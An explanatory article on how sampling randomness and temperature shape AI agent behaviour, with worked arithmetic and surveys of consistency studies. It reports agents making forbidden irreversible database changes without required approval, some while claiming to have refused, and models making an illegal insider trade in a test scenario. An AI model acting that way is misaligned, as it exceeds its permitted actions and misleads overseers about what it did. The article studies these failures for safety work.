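# Sampling randomness in deployed AI agents, as a hazard and as a safeguard

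## How random draws become an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, carries out a task over many steps. The agent plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a company's order database, reads the results and chooses its next action. Two agents with the same model and instructions can still act differently, because software usually picks each small piece of the model's text at random, according to probabilities that the model computes.

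One such random selection is a *draw*. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from first instruction to last action, and an agent's *fleet* is all of its copies and runs in use. A fleet may make millions of runs, so an action that is very unlikely in any one run can still occur in some of them. The same randomness also lets an operator draw again and compare the results. How much that helps depends on why a failure was rare. A failure is a *rare draw* if it could occur in any run of a situation but seldom does. If it occurs in most runs of a situation that seldom arises, it is the result of a *rare situation*, and a new draw will probably fail as well.

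### From scores to a token

Language models read and write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It computes a score for each of them based on the text so far, called the context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, works through the arithmetic for a customer-support agent that has just received a refund request. The example reduces the vocabulary to four tokens, one for each thing the agent might do next, with scores from 2.5 down to −1.0.

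Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. At T = 1 the token for looking up the order has exp(2.5) ≈ 12.18, the four exponentials add up to about 19.13, and the lookup therefore gets 63.7%. Hydari and Iqbal repeat the calculation at two other temperatures, leaving the scores alone:

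| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a human | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. The scores for lookup and denial differ by 3.5, which makes lookup about 33 times as likely as denial at T = 1, about 1,100 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 6 times as likely at T = 2.

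The software in effect lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, then generates a random number in that range. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and a number above roughly 0.981 selects the denial. The software then adds the chosen token to the context, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete.

A standard network computes its scores by ordinary arithmetic, and the explicit randomness enters when the software selects a token. Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network moves randomly among lines of reasoning while it computes the scores. This also holds for models that reason at length before they act. They write their reasoning as tokens, usually drawn one after another, so two runs can diverge at many points in a long chain of reasoning.

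### Greedy decoding and top-p

An operator can avoid the random draw by using *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. In the refund example, the agent would then always look up the order. People also call this temperature zero, because as T falls towards zero, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. Software treats T = 0 itself as a special case, since the formula would divide by zero.

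A milder intervention is to keep the draw but cut off the least likely tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed the version now known as top-p or nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They were working with GPT-2, a small model by present standards. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text fell into loops. A story about unicorns in the Andes, for example, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. When they drew from the full distribution instead, the text became incoherent. They blamed the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often.

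Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest. In the refund example at T = 1 with a threshold of 0.9, the two most probable actions total only 83.9%, so top-p also keeps the clarifying question, which brings the total to 98.1%. It then removes denial and rescales the other three to about 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. The size of the set changes from step to step. It is small when one token is much more probable than the others and large when many are plausible. Top-k, an older method, keeps the same number of tokens at every step.

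In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could follow in the language the model imitates. This guarantee does not protect against a command that deletes the wrong folder, because such a command can be entirely plausible text.

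### From a token to a different run

In a chatbot, a different draw often means only a different wording. An agent acts on its text, and it does so in a loop:

1. Software assembles the context from the instructions, the conversation, retrieved documents, descriptions of the available tools and earlier results.
2. The model generates text, one token at a time.
3. A parser reads the text and turns it into an action, such as a tool call.
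4. The tool carries out the action and returns a result.
5. Software adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again, until the agent stops.

Now let two runs begin with the same refund request and an identical context. Both start to write a tool call, and both get as far as the tool's name. In one run the draw gives `lookup_order`, and the agent goes on to fill in order number A173. In the other the draw gives `escalate_case`, with "refund dispute" as the reason. Suppose the order record shows that the goods arrived broken. The run that looked up the order now has this fact in its context, and a refund becomes a likely next step. The run that escalated has only a confirmation that a human will take over. It never sees the record, and the customer waits. From that token on, the model computes its scores from two different contexts, and each further step can widen the gap. (A real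 vocabulary splits such tool names into fragments, so the runs would part at the first fragment that differs.)

The size of a difference in text is a poor guide to its effect. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a data agent may write a database query for customers whose status is "active", or it may write one that also includes customers whose status is "pending". The few extra tokens in the second query change which customers it returns.

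The quantity that matters most for safety work is the *failure probability*, the chance that one run, in a given situation, contains a particular harmful action. If the harm takes a single token at a single step, the failure probability is that token's probability. Most harms take many tokens, and an agent can reach them by many routes. The probability of each route is the product of the probabilities of all its draws (and of any chance events in the tools and the outside world), and the failure probability is the sum over the routes. There are far too many possible runs to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. In practice, people have to estimate the failure probability by watching runs.

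### What else varies, and what a seed controls

The draws come from a *pseudo-random* number generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but follow entirely from a starting value, the seed. The same seed and the same probabilities therefore produce the same tokens. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2 write 40 tokens each at temperature 0.8. Given the same seed on an ordinary processor, the copies should match token for token, even though every token comes from a draw. The match can fail if one copy uses one extra random number, because the two generators are then out of step.

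Deployed agents vary for other reasons as well, and the seed does not reach those. The table condenses Hydari and Iqbal's longer list.

| Source of variation | What changes between runs | Does a fixed seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| The draw | Which token the software selects | Yes, if the probabilities are the same |
| Serving hardware and software | The scores themselves, slightly | No |
| The assembled context | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools | No |
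| The outside world | Web pages, databases, clocks, people's replies | No |

The serving hardware is the least obvious source of variation. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the server rounds its sums. This is one reason outputs can vary even at temperature zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) illustrates the effect with GPT-4.1, whose reported probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of requests containing only the letter "x". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it.

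For these reasons, the companies that have offered a seed setting make only limited promises about it. OpenAI describes outputs as "mostly" identical when the seed, all other settings and an identifier for its server configuration match. Microsoft warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. OpenAI may also be phasing out the setting. A developer who asked *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on its forum found no seed setting in the company's newer Responses interface, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls.

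A test can pass and then fail for several reasons. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists a genuine defect, an artefact of sampling, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. To tell them apart, an engineer has to replay the run several times with the context and tool results fixed, so that only the random draws vary. If the failure recurs in most replays, an unlucky draw probably didn't cause it.

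### Why developers keep the randomness

Despite these problems, developers have three main reasons to use sampling instead of greedy decoding in agents. First, people want varied writing, and the most probable text tends to be dull or repetitive. Second, sampling helps an agent explore. A coding agent can look into a bug through different files or try different designs for the fix. If the likeliest approach is wrong, greedy decoding will tend to take it every time. Third, on a hard problem an operator can run several attempts and keep the best one, or take the most common answer (*self-consistency*), which only helps if the attempts differ.

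The loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 are still a concern with newer models. Google Cloud tells users of Gemini 3 to leave the temperature at its default of 1.0, because the company optimised the model's reasoning for that value and a lower one may cause looping or worse performance.

Developers can no longer choose the temperature or top-p on many of the newer commercial models, so they have to plan for random draws when they build agents on them. Anthropic rejects requests that change either setting from its default on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and says that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on the earlier ones. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove both settings whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon ignores the settings, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini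 4 Argon*. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives the most explicit values in its model card *Claude Fable 5.1*: temperature 1.0 or unset, and top-p 0.99 or unset. At those values, the denial in the refund example, which has a 1.9% chance, would still be possible because the three likelier actions add up to only 98.1%.

### Two formulas

Suppose that an agent makes n independent runs, so that the draws in one have no bearing on the draws in another, and that each run has failure probability p. One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n runs avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. It follows that:

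- the probability of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n;
- the probability of failure in all n runs is p^n.

The first formula shows why a large fleet is hazardous, since the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. The second applies when harm requires all n draws to fail. That probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is why redrawing might prevent harm. If p is 1%, a hundred runs have about a 63% chance of at least one failure, while the chance that three runs all fail is one in a million.

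Repeating a run prevents errors only to the extent that the runs fail independently, so it helps more with errors caused by a rare draw than with errors caused by a rare situation. Two support agents might each wrongly deny one refund request in a thousand, for different reasons. Agent A has a 0.1% chance of doing so on every request. Agent B denies nearly every request that has a certain odd wording, and one request in a thousand has it. Across a fleet that handles each fresh request once, the two agents produce practically the same number of wrongful denials. If the operator instead runs every request twice and denies a refund only when both runs deny it, Agent A's wrongful denials fall to about one request in a million. Agent B's stay close to one in a thousand, because the odd wording is there in both runs. The operator could not have predicted this difference from the overall failure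 rate, which was the same for both agents.

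## How small risks add up over many runs

Suppose that every run of an agent has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and that the runs are independent. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n then gives the chance that a fleet has at least one failure in n runs:

| Runs | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
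| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, ten thousand runs produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing any is only 63%. There is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, which brings the average up to one. For n runs with a small failure probability p, the chance of no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np), so the risk depends almost entirely on the product np. If a fleet grows tenfold, p has to fall tenfold to keep the risk the same. For a million runs to carry only a 1% chance of any failure, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

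### Steps within a run

The same arithmetic applies inside a run. If each of a run's T steps has an independent chance e of going wrong, the run fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^T. With a one-in-a-million risk at each step, a run of a hundred steps fails about once in 10,000 times. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error in only 37% of runs.

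Steps are rarely independent, because each one adds to the context for the next. The exact chance that a whole run goes well is therefore the chance that step 1 goes well, times the chance that step 2 goes well given that step 1 did, and so on. These conditional probabilities can rise or fall during a run. For example, a support agent may be less likely to deny a valid refund after reading the order record, and more likely to do so when its context is full of old tool results.

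Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks of varying length, with three tries at each and a temperature of 0.7. In the standard agent set-up, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take over two hours. They concluded that success falls faster than it would if the risk of failure at each step were constant. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have four times as many steps, a constant risk would mean solving 0.758^4, or about 33%, of them, but the model solved 22%.

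That example is not typical of their results. Across all ten models, the average success rate on the 30-to-120-minute tasks was 50.5%, compared with the 45.6% predicted by the same rule, and eight of the models did better than predicted. Results on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes were mixed. Khanal and colleagues also suggest that errors lead to further errors within a run. That may well be true, but it would not explain a faster decline, because bunching the same number of errors into fewer runs leaves more runs with none.

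The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### Rare draws and rare situations

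Runs in a real fleet carry unequal risks. If run i has failure probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n), or 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

Suppose that 9,990 runs carry no risk and ten carry a risk of 10% each. The average risk per run is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one failure is 65%, much as before. But now an operator who could identify those ten runs and send them to a human would remove all the risk.

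Support agents A and B made wrongful denials equally often, but they were close to two different extremes. In case A, every run has a 0.0001 probability of failure. In case B, the agent always fails in one situation out of 10,000 and never fails in the rest. A "situation" here is everything in the agent's context at the start of a run, plus the state of the tools and data it will use.

| | Case A | Case B |
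|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate across the fleet | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 fresh runs | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that a failed situation fails again when re-run | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Chance that two runs of a randomly chosen situation both fail | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Counting failures across the fleet cannot tell these cases apart, however long the count goes on, because each fresh run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in both. If situations arrive independently, the number of failures follows exactly the same distribution in both cases. (If they arrive in bursts, for example because many agents read the same faulty web page on the same day, the failures will cluster, which is a hint of case B.)

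Re-running the same situation does tell them apart. Let p vary from one situation to another, with average μ. The chance that two independent runs of the same situation both fail is the average of p², and

average of p² = μ² + variance of p.

The fleet-wide failure rate gives only the mean failure probability, μ, and not how much that probability varies between situations. In case A the variance is zero, so requiring two failures squares the risk. In case B the variance is nearly equal to μ, so a second run doesn't reduce the risk. Most real failures probably lie in between. For example, if one situation in 5,000 has a failure probability of 50%, the fleet-wide rate is again 1 in 10,000, but the probability that two runs both fail is 1 in 20,000.

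*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, a statistic borrowed from psychology and medicine. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks; the rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail results, it is 0 in case A and 1 in case B. The paper compares two hypothetical agents that both get 73% of answers right but have correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formula above, when the first agent gets an answer wrong, it has about a 75% chance of getting the same question wrong on its next attempt, compared with about 49% for the second agent.

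They also measured this correlation by running models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that test general assistants. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o got 6.6% right, with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 got 44% right, with a correlation of 0.63. The stronger model's results depended more on the question and less on luck.

A few repeats may not be enough to distinguish a persistent failure from run-to-run variation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, runs each task three times and counts how often a failed item fails again in either of the other two runs. This count alone cannot show that a failure is persistent, because an item that fails half the time has a 75% chance of failing at least once in two more runs.

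### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who repeat their tests usually report two measures. The first, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made m runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Say an agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Only one of them picks out all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

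Pass@k is the relevant measure for an operator who can recognise a good result and discard the others, but a customer who needs the agent to work every time will care about pass^k.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks. The runs covered three open-weight models, two agent frameworks and two temperature settings, with ten tries per task for each combination. In one combination, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries but only 15.5% all five times, a gap of 37.4 percentage points. The overall benchmark score varied much less, since luck on individual tasks partly cancels out. The best and worst of ten complete runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

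For one task with a fixed success probability and independent runs, pass^k equals p^k, where p is the average success rate. For a mixture of easy and hard tasks, p^k can be far too low, so pass^k has to be measured with repeated runs. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, p is 50% and p^5 is 3%, but pass^5 is 50%. The table compares the two methods for four models, two from Bjarnason and colleagues (k = 5) and two from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on simple questions (k = 4).

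| Model | Average success on one try | All k tries succeed | Predicted by p^k | All k tries fail | Predicted by (1 − p)^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 47.1% | 12.1% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% | 16.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 2.1% | under 0.001% |

The shortcut makes the models look less consistent than they are and redrawing look far more effective than it is. An operator who relied on it would expect DeepSWE-preview to fail all five tries on 12% of tasks, but the true figure was 47%. Even for a single task, the shortcut can give the wrong answer if the runs share something that may be wrong, such as a memory file or a database.

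Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four of its questions correctly four times each.

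Most of the drop to 86% came from having to get four different questions right, and less came from repetition. When the five models only had to answer the same question correctly four times, they scored between 93.8% and 97.5%. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its tries. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent of the 18, almost all of the shortfall came from such questions. Allowing it four tries instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so its mistakes on this test were close to case B.

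This may not hold for other work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which probably favours persistent failures, and they tested single answers without tools. Their results still show how narrow a "situation" can be. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Rephrasing a request before the second try might therefore avoid some failures that an exact repeat would not.

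### How much agents vary between identical runs

Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is the broadest comparison of agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models five times per task, on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

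*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported a lower range, 30% to 75%, from an earlier version with 14 models. The team later found that its formula had scored a task zero if the runs disagreed at all, so the old figure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

The researchers also combined consistency, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved much more slowly than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where models allowed it, so the scores may overstate how consistent some agents are in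 normal use.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested agents at a temperature of 1.0 instead, with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, ten times each. Their choice and order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1 between runs. The arguments they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less stable, at 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

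The long-task study by Khanal and colleagues includes three repeats but is of limited use here. Its "variance amplification factor" compares how much success rates differ between tasks, so it doesn't show how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task.

### When variation does harm

Most of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan found no significant relationship between varied arguments and failure, because many of the differences were trivial, such as "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Variation in which tools the agents chose mattered more. Agents completed the task correctly in 90% of runs where their choice of tools was most stable, and in 61% where it was less stable. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Its test checked whether the agents had completed the task, so an occasional email to the wrong person would hardly affect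 the correlation.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports similar results for clinical agents that repeated each task five times. The substance of an agent's orders varied only on tasks that it failed at least once. In two groups of runs, the agent passed all five times and only an order's label varied, while the code that identifies the order stayed the same.

Consistency is also a poor measure of safety. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks, but its outcome consistency is 0.80 because it fails so regularly, while an agent that solves 66.5% scores 0.69. An agent that did something disastrous in one of every 10,000 runs of every task, and succeeded in the rest, would score 0.9996.

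Few of these studies look at severe actions. One exception is Rabanser and colleagues, who had an AI judge check for broken rules on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare, and the most common problem was a wrong charge or refund. But they ran only 26 customer-service tasks, five times each, which is far too few runs to observe a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Researchers need forecasting methods to study failures that rare.

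*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeated harm. Nine models worked on 20 business tasks, mostly 8 or 16 times each, at temperature 0.6. After every run, software compared the database with its starting state and recorded any irreversible change outside the agent's task. This check worked better than reading what the agents wrote, because models from one family made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused to.

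In one task, the agent had instructions to stop until a review board had approved a change. Models from all six families went ahead without approval at least once. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. Across the study, no model did damage on every run of any task. A test with one run per task would often have missed the problem. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run did no damage 80% of the time on average.

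These results lie between case A and case B. The risk depended heavily on the task: Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on seven. Within a risky task, whether the model did damage still depended on the random draw. If an operator had Opus 4.6 propose its actions twice on the review-board task, and carried out the change only when both proposals included it, the chance of damage would fall from about 16% to 2.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it would fall only from 75% to 56%. Both estimates assume that the proposals are independent and as risky as full runs. The operator would have to compare the proposals before acting on either, because a second run cannot undo the damage from the first.

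Khurdi's finding that no task fails every time may not extend to deployed agents. If an agent always fails in one situation out of 10,000, a set of 20 tasks written in advance would almost never include that situation. Re-running recorded incidents from real use is a more promising way to find such failures.

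## What temperature does to rare harmful actions

Lowering the temperature makes a model's unlikely actions rarer, including harmful ones, so developers often treat a low temperature as a safety setting. But if a harmful action is the model's most likely choice, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent.

### The rule for two options

Suppose that at some step a model will write either a harmful token, with score z_h, or a safe one, with score z_s. The *odds* of harm are the probability of the harmful token divided by the probability of the safe one, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. The odds depend only on the gap between the two scores, divided by the temperature:

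odds at T = exp((z_h − z_s) / T) = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

Temperature T therefore raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so odds of 1/99 become 1/9,801. At T = 2 the power is ½, so the same odds become about 1/10. The table converts these odds back into probabilities.

| Harmful token at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.000001% | 0.0002% | 1.0% |
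| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 0% | 30.8% | 35.9% | 44.9% |
| 60% | 100% | 69.2% | 64.1% | 55.1% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90.9% |

With two options, changing the temperature never moves a token's probability from one side of 50% to the other. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely token even more likely and the other one rarer. Proportionally, the effect is largest on tokens that are already rare. Halving the temperature makes a 1-in-10,000 token 10,000 times rarer, but only reduces a 40% token to 31%.

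Support agent A, which has a 0.1% chance of wrongly denying each request, would therefore improve at T = 0.5. If the denial depends on a single token, the chance falls to about one in a million. Agent B, which fails on one odd wording, would fail on that wording at least as reliably at the lower temperature.

### Many small options, and whole runs

With more than two tokens, the rule still holds for the odds between any pair of them. A token's own probability changes with temperature at the rate

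dp_i / dT = p_i (z̄ − z_i) / T²

where z̄ is the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. Tokens that score below the average gain as T rises, and those above it lose. The average itself falls as T rises, so a middling token can gain at first and lose later. In the refund example, escalation to a human rises from 8.7% at T = 0.5 to about 26% between T = 3 and T = 4, then drifts back towards 25%.

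Large numbers of improbable tokens gain far more together than one token with the same total probability. Say the safe token has 90% at T = 1 and a single harmful token has the other 10%. At T = 2 the harmful token gets 25%. Now divide that 10% equally among 10,000 tokens, so that each has 0.001%. At T = 2 they take 97% between them. In general, if k equally likely tokens share the tail, then

tail-to-safe ratio at T = k^(1 − 1/T) × (ratio at T = 1)^(1/T)

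The factor in front is 1 for a single token. For 10,000 tokens it is 100 at T = 2 and 1/10,000 at T = 0.5. This is why sampled text becomes incoherent at high temperatures without a cut-off such as top-p. The same arithmetic applies to a harm that an agent can begin in many ways, such as overwriting a file with any of a hundred commands.

Over a whole run, multiple steps can amplify or reverse temperature's effect on a single token. If an agent has a 1% chance of producing a harmful token at each of 20 independent steps at T = 1, its failure probability over the run is 18%. This rises to 85% at T = 2 and falls to 0.2% at T = 0.5. The effect can reverse when harm requires several choices that are each likely. Suppose it requires two choices in a row, with probabilities of 60% and 55% at T = 1. The run then ends in harm 33% of the time. Because each harmful choice is more likely than the alternative,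 lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the failure probability to 41%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%.

Both calculations also hold the scores fixed. In a real run, a different token changes the context and therefore every later score, so researchers have to measure the effect of temperature on an agent.

### Temperature and agents' violations

The clearest measurements come from an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which reuses an insider-trading scenario published by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. A scripted history puts the model in the role of a company's trading agent and leads up to a single decision. Software then checks whether the model's next turn makes the illegal trade. Libert and colleagues ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p switched off and 300 samples per model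 at each temperature.

| Model | Share of samples with the illegal trade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% throughout, falling slightly as T rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% throughout |

For DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, the insider trade seems to be a minority choice that becomes more frequent at higher temperatures. More than half of Qwen's increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3, well within the range developers consider cautious. Someone who tested DeepSeek at T = 0 and deployed it at T = 0.6 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. Mistral Small behaved as if the harmful choice were its most likely one, so lowering its temperature as a precaution would have slightly increased insider trading.

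A single choice between two tokens could not have produced DeepSeek's curve, because the less likely token's probability only increases as T rises. The trade depends on many draws within the model's turn, so a more complicated curve isn't surprising. Sampling error is too small to explain the rise. When the researchers repeated a batch of 300 six times at one temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with up to 48 points between temperatures. This variation was no smaller at low temperatures, and the next section explains why.

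The near-zero rates of insider trading in three models are harder to interpret. Libert and colleagues suggest that these models may have a firm disposition against insider trading or may have learned to recognise a published test, but they cannot tell which. GPT-5's constant rate across temperatures is even weaker evidence, because developers have reported that OpenAI's interface accepts only a temperature of 1 for that model.

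Wording affected violation rates even more than temperature did. With the temperature fixed at 0.7, the researchers varied details that should be irrelevant to the decision, such as the company's name, the names of the tools and the phrasing of the messages. DeepSeek's violation rate varied by 71 percentage points, Qwen's by 49 and Mistral's by 71. Llama 3.3 70B, the seventh model, ranged from 0% to 88.7%. The wording largely determined whether the harmful choice was the less common one. A developer who finds a safe temperature for one version of a prompt therefore learns little about the next version.

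South Korea's AI safety institute found that temperature made no significant difference to how often one closed model handled tasks safely. It ran the model five times at each of the same eleven temperatures. The test was part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries tested agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information.

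This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is an average over many tasks. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent fails half of its tasks 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Those rates become 6% and 94% at T = 0.5, and 33% and 67% at T = 2, but the average is always 50%. The Korean model passed about 46% of tasks on average in the main exercise, so increases and decreases in failure rates could largely cancel out. Scoring errors could also hide a modest change. Two other AI models did the scoring, and in the main exercise they disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

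A separate part of the exercise varied the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 for two open models working on simulated hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. It measured success rates, which reflect capability, so it doesn't show whether the models became more willing to do harm. One model's success rate fell at higher temperatures and the other's did not change significantly. Seah and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the other sampling settings. The stable model had a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, while the other had no cut-off. This is consistent with how sampling works, since a cut-off limits how many improbable tokens can become more likely as temperature rises, but the testers did not swap the settings to check.

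### Temperature and refusals

Researchers have tested more prompts in chat, where they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested 876 such requests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

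| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but not more compliant. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. If so, the lower compliance would not be a sign of better judgment. However, the study did not measure coherence, and many current models run at T = 1.0 by default.

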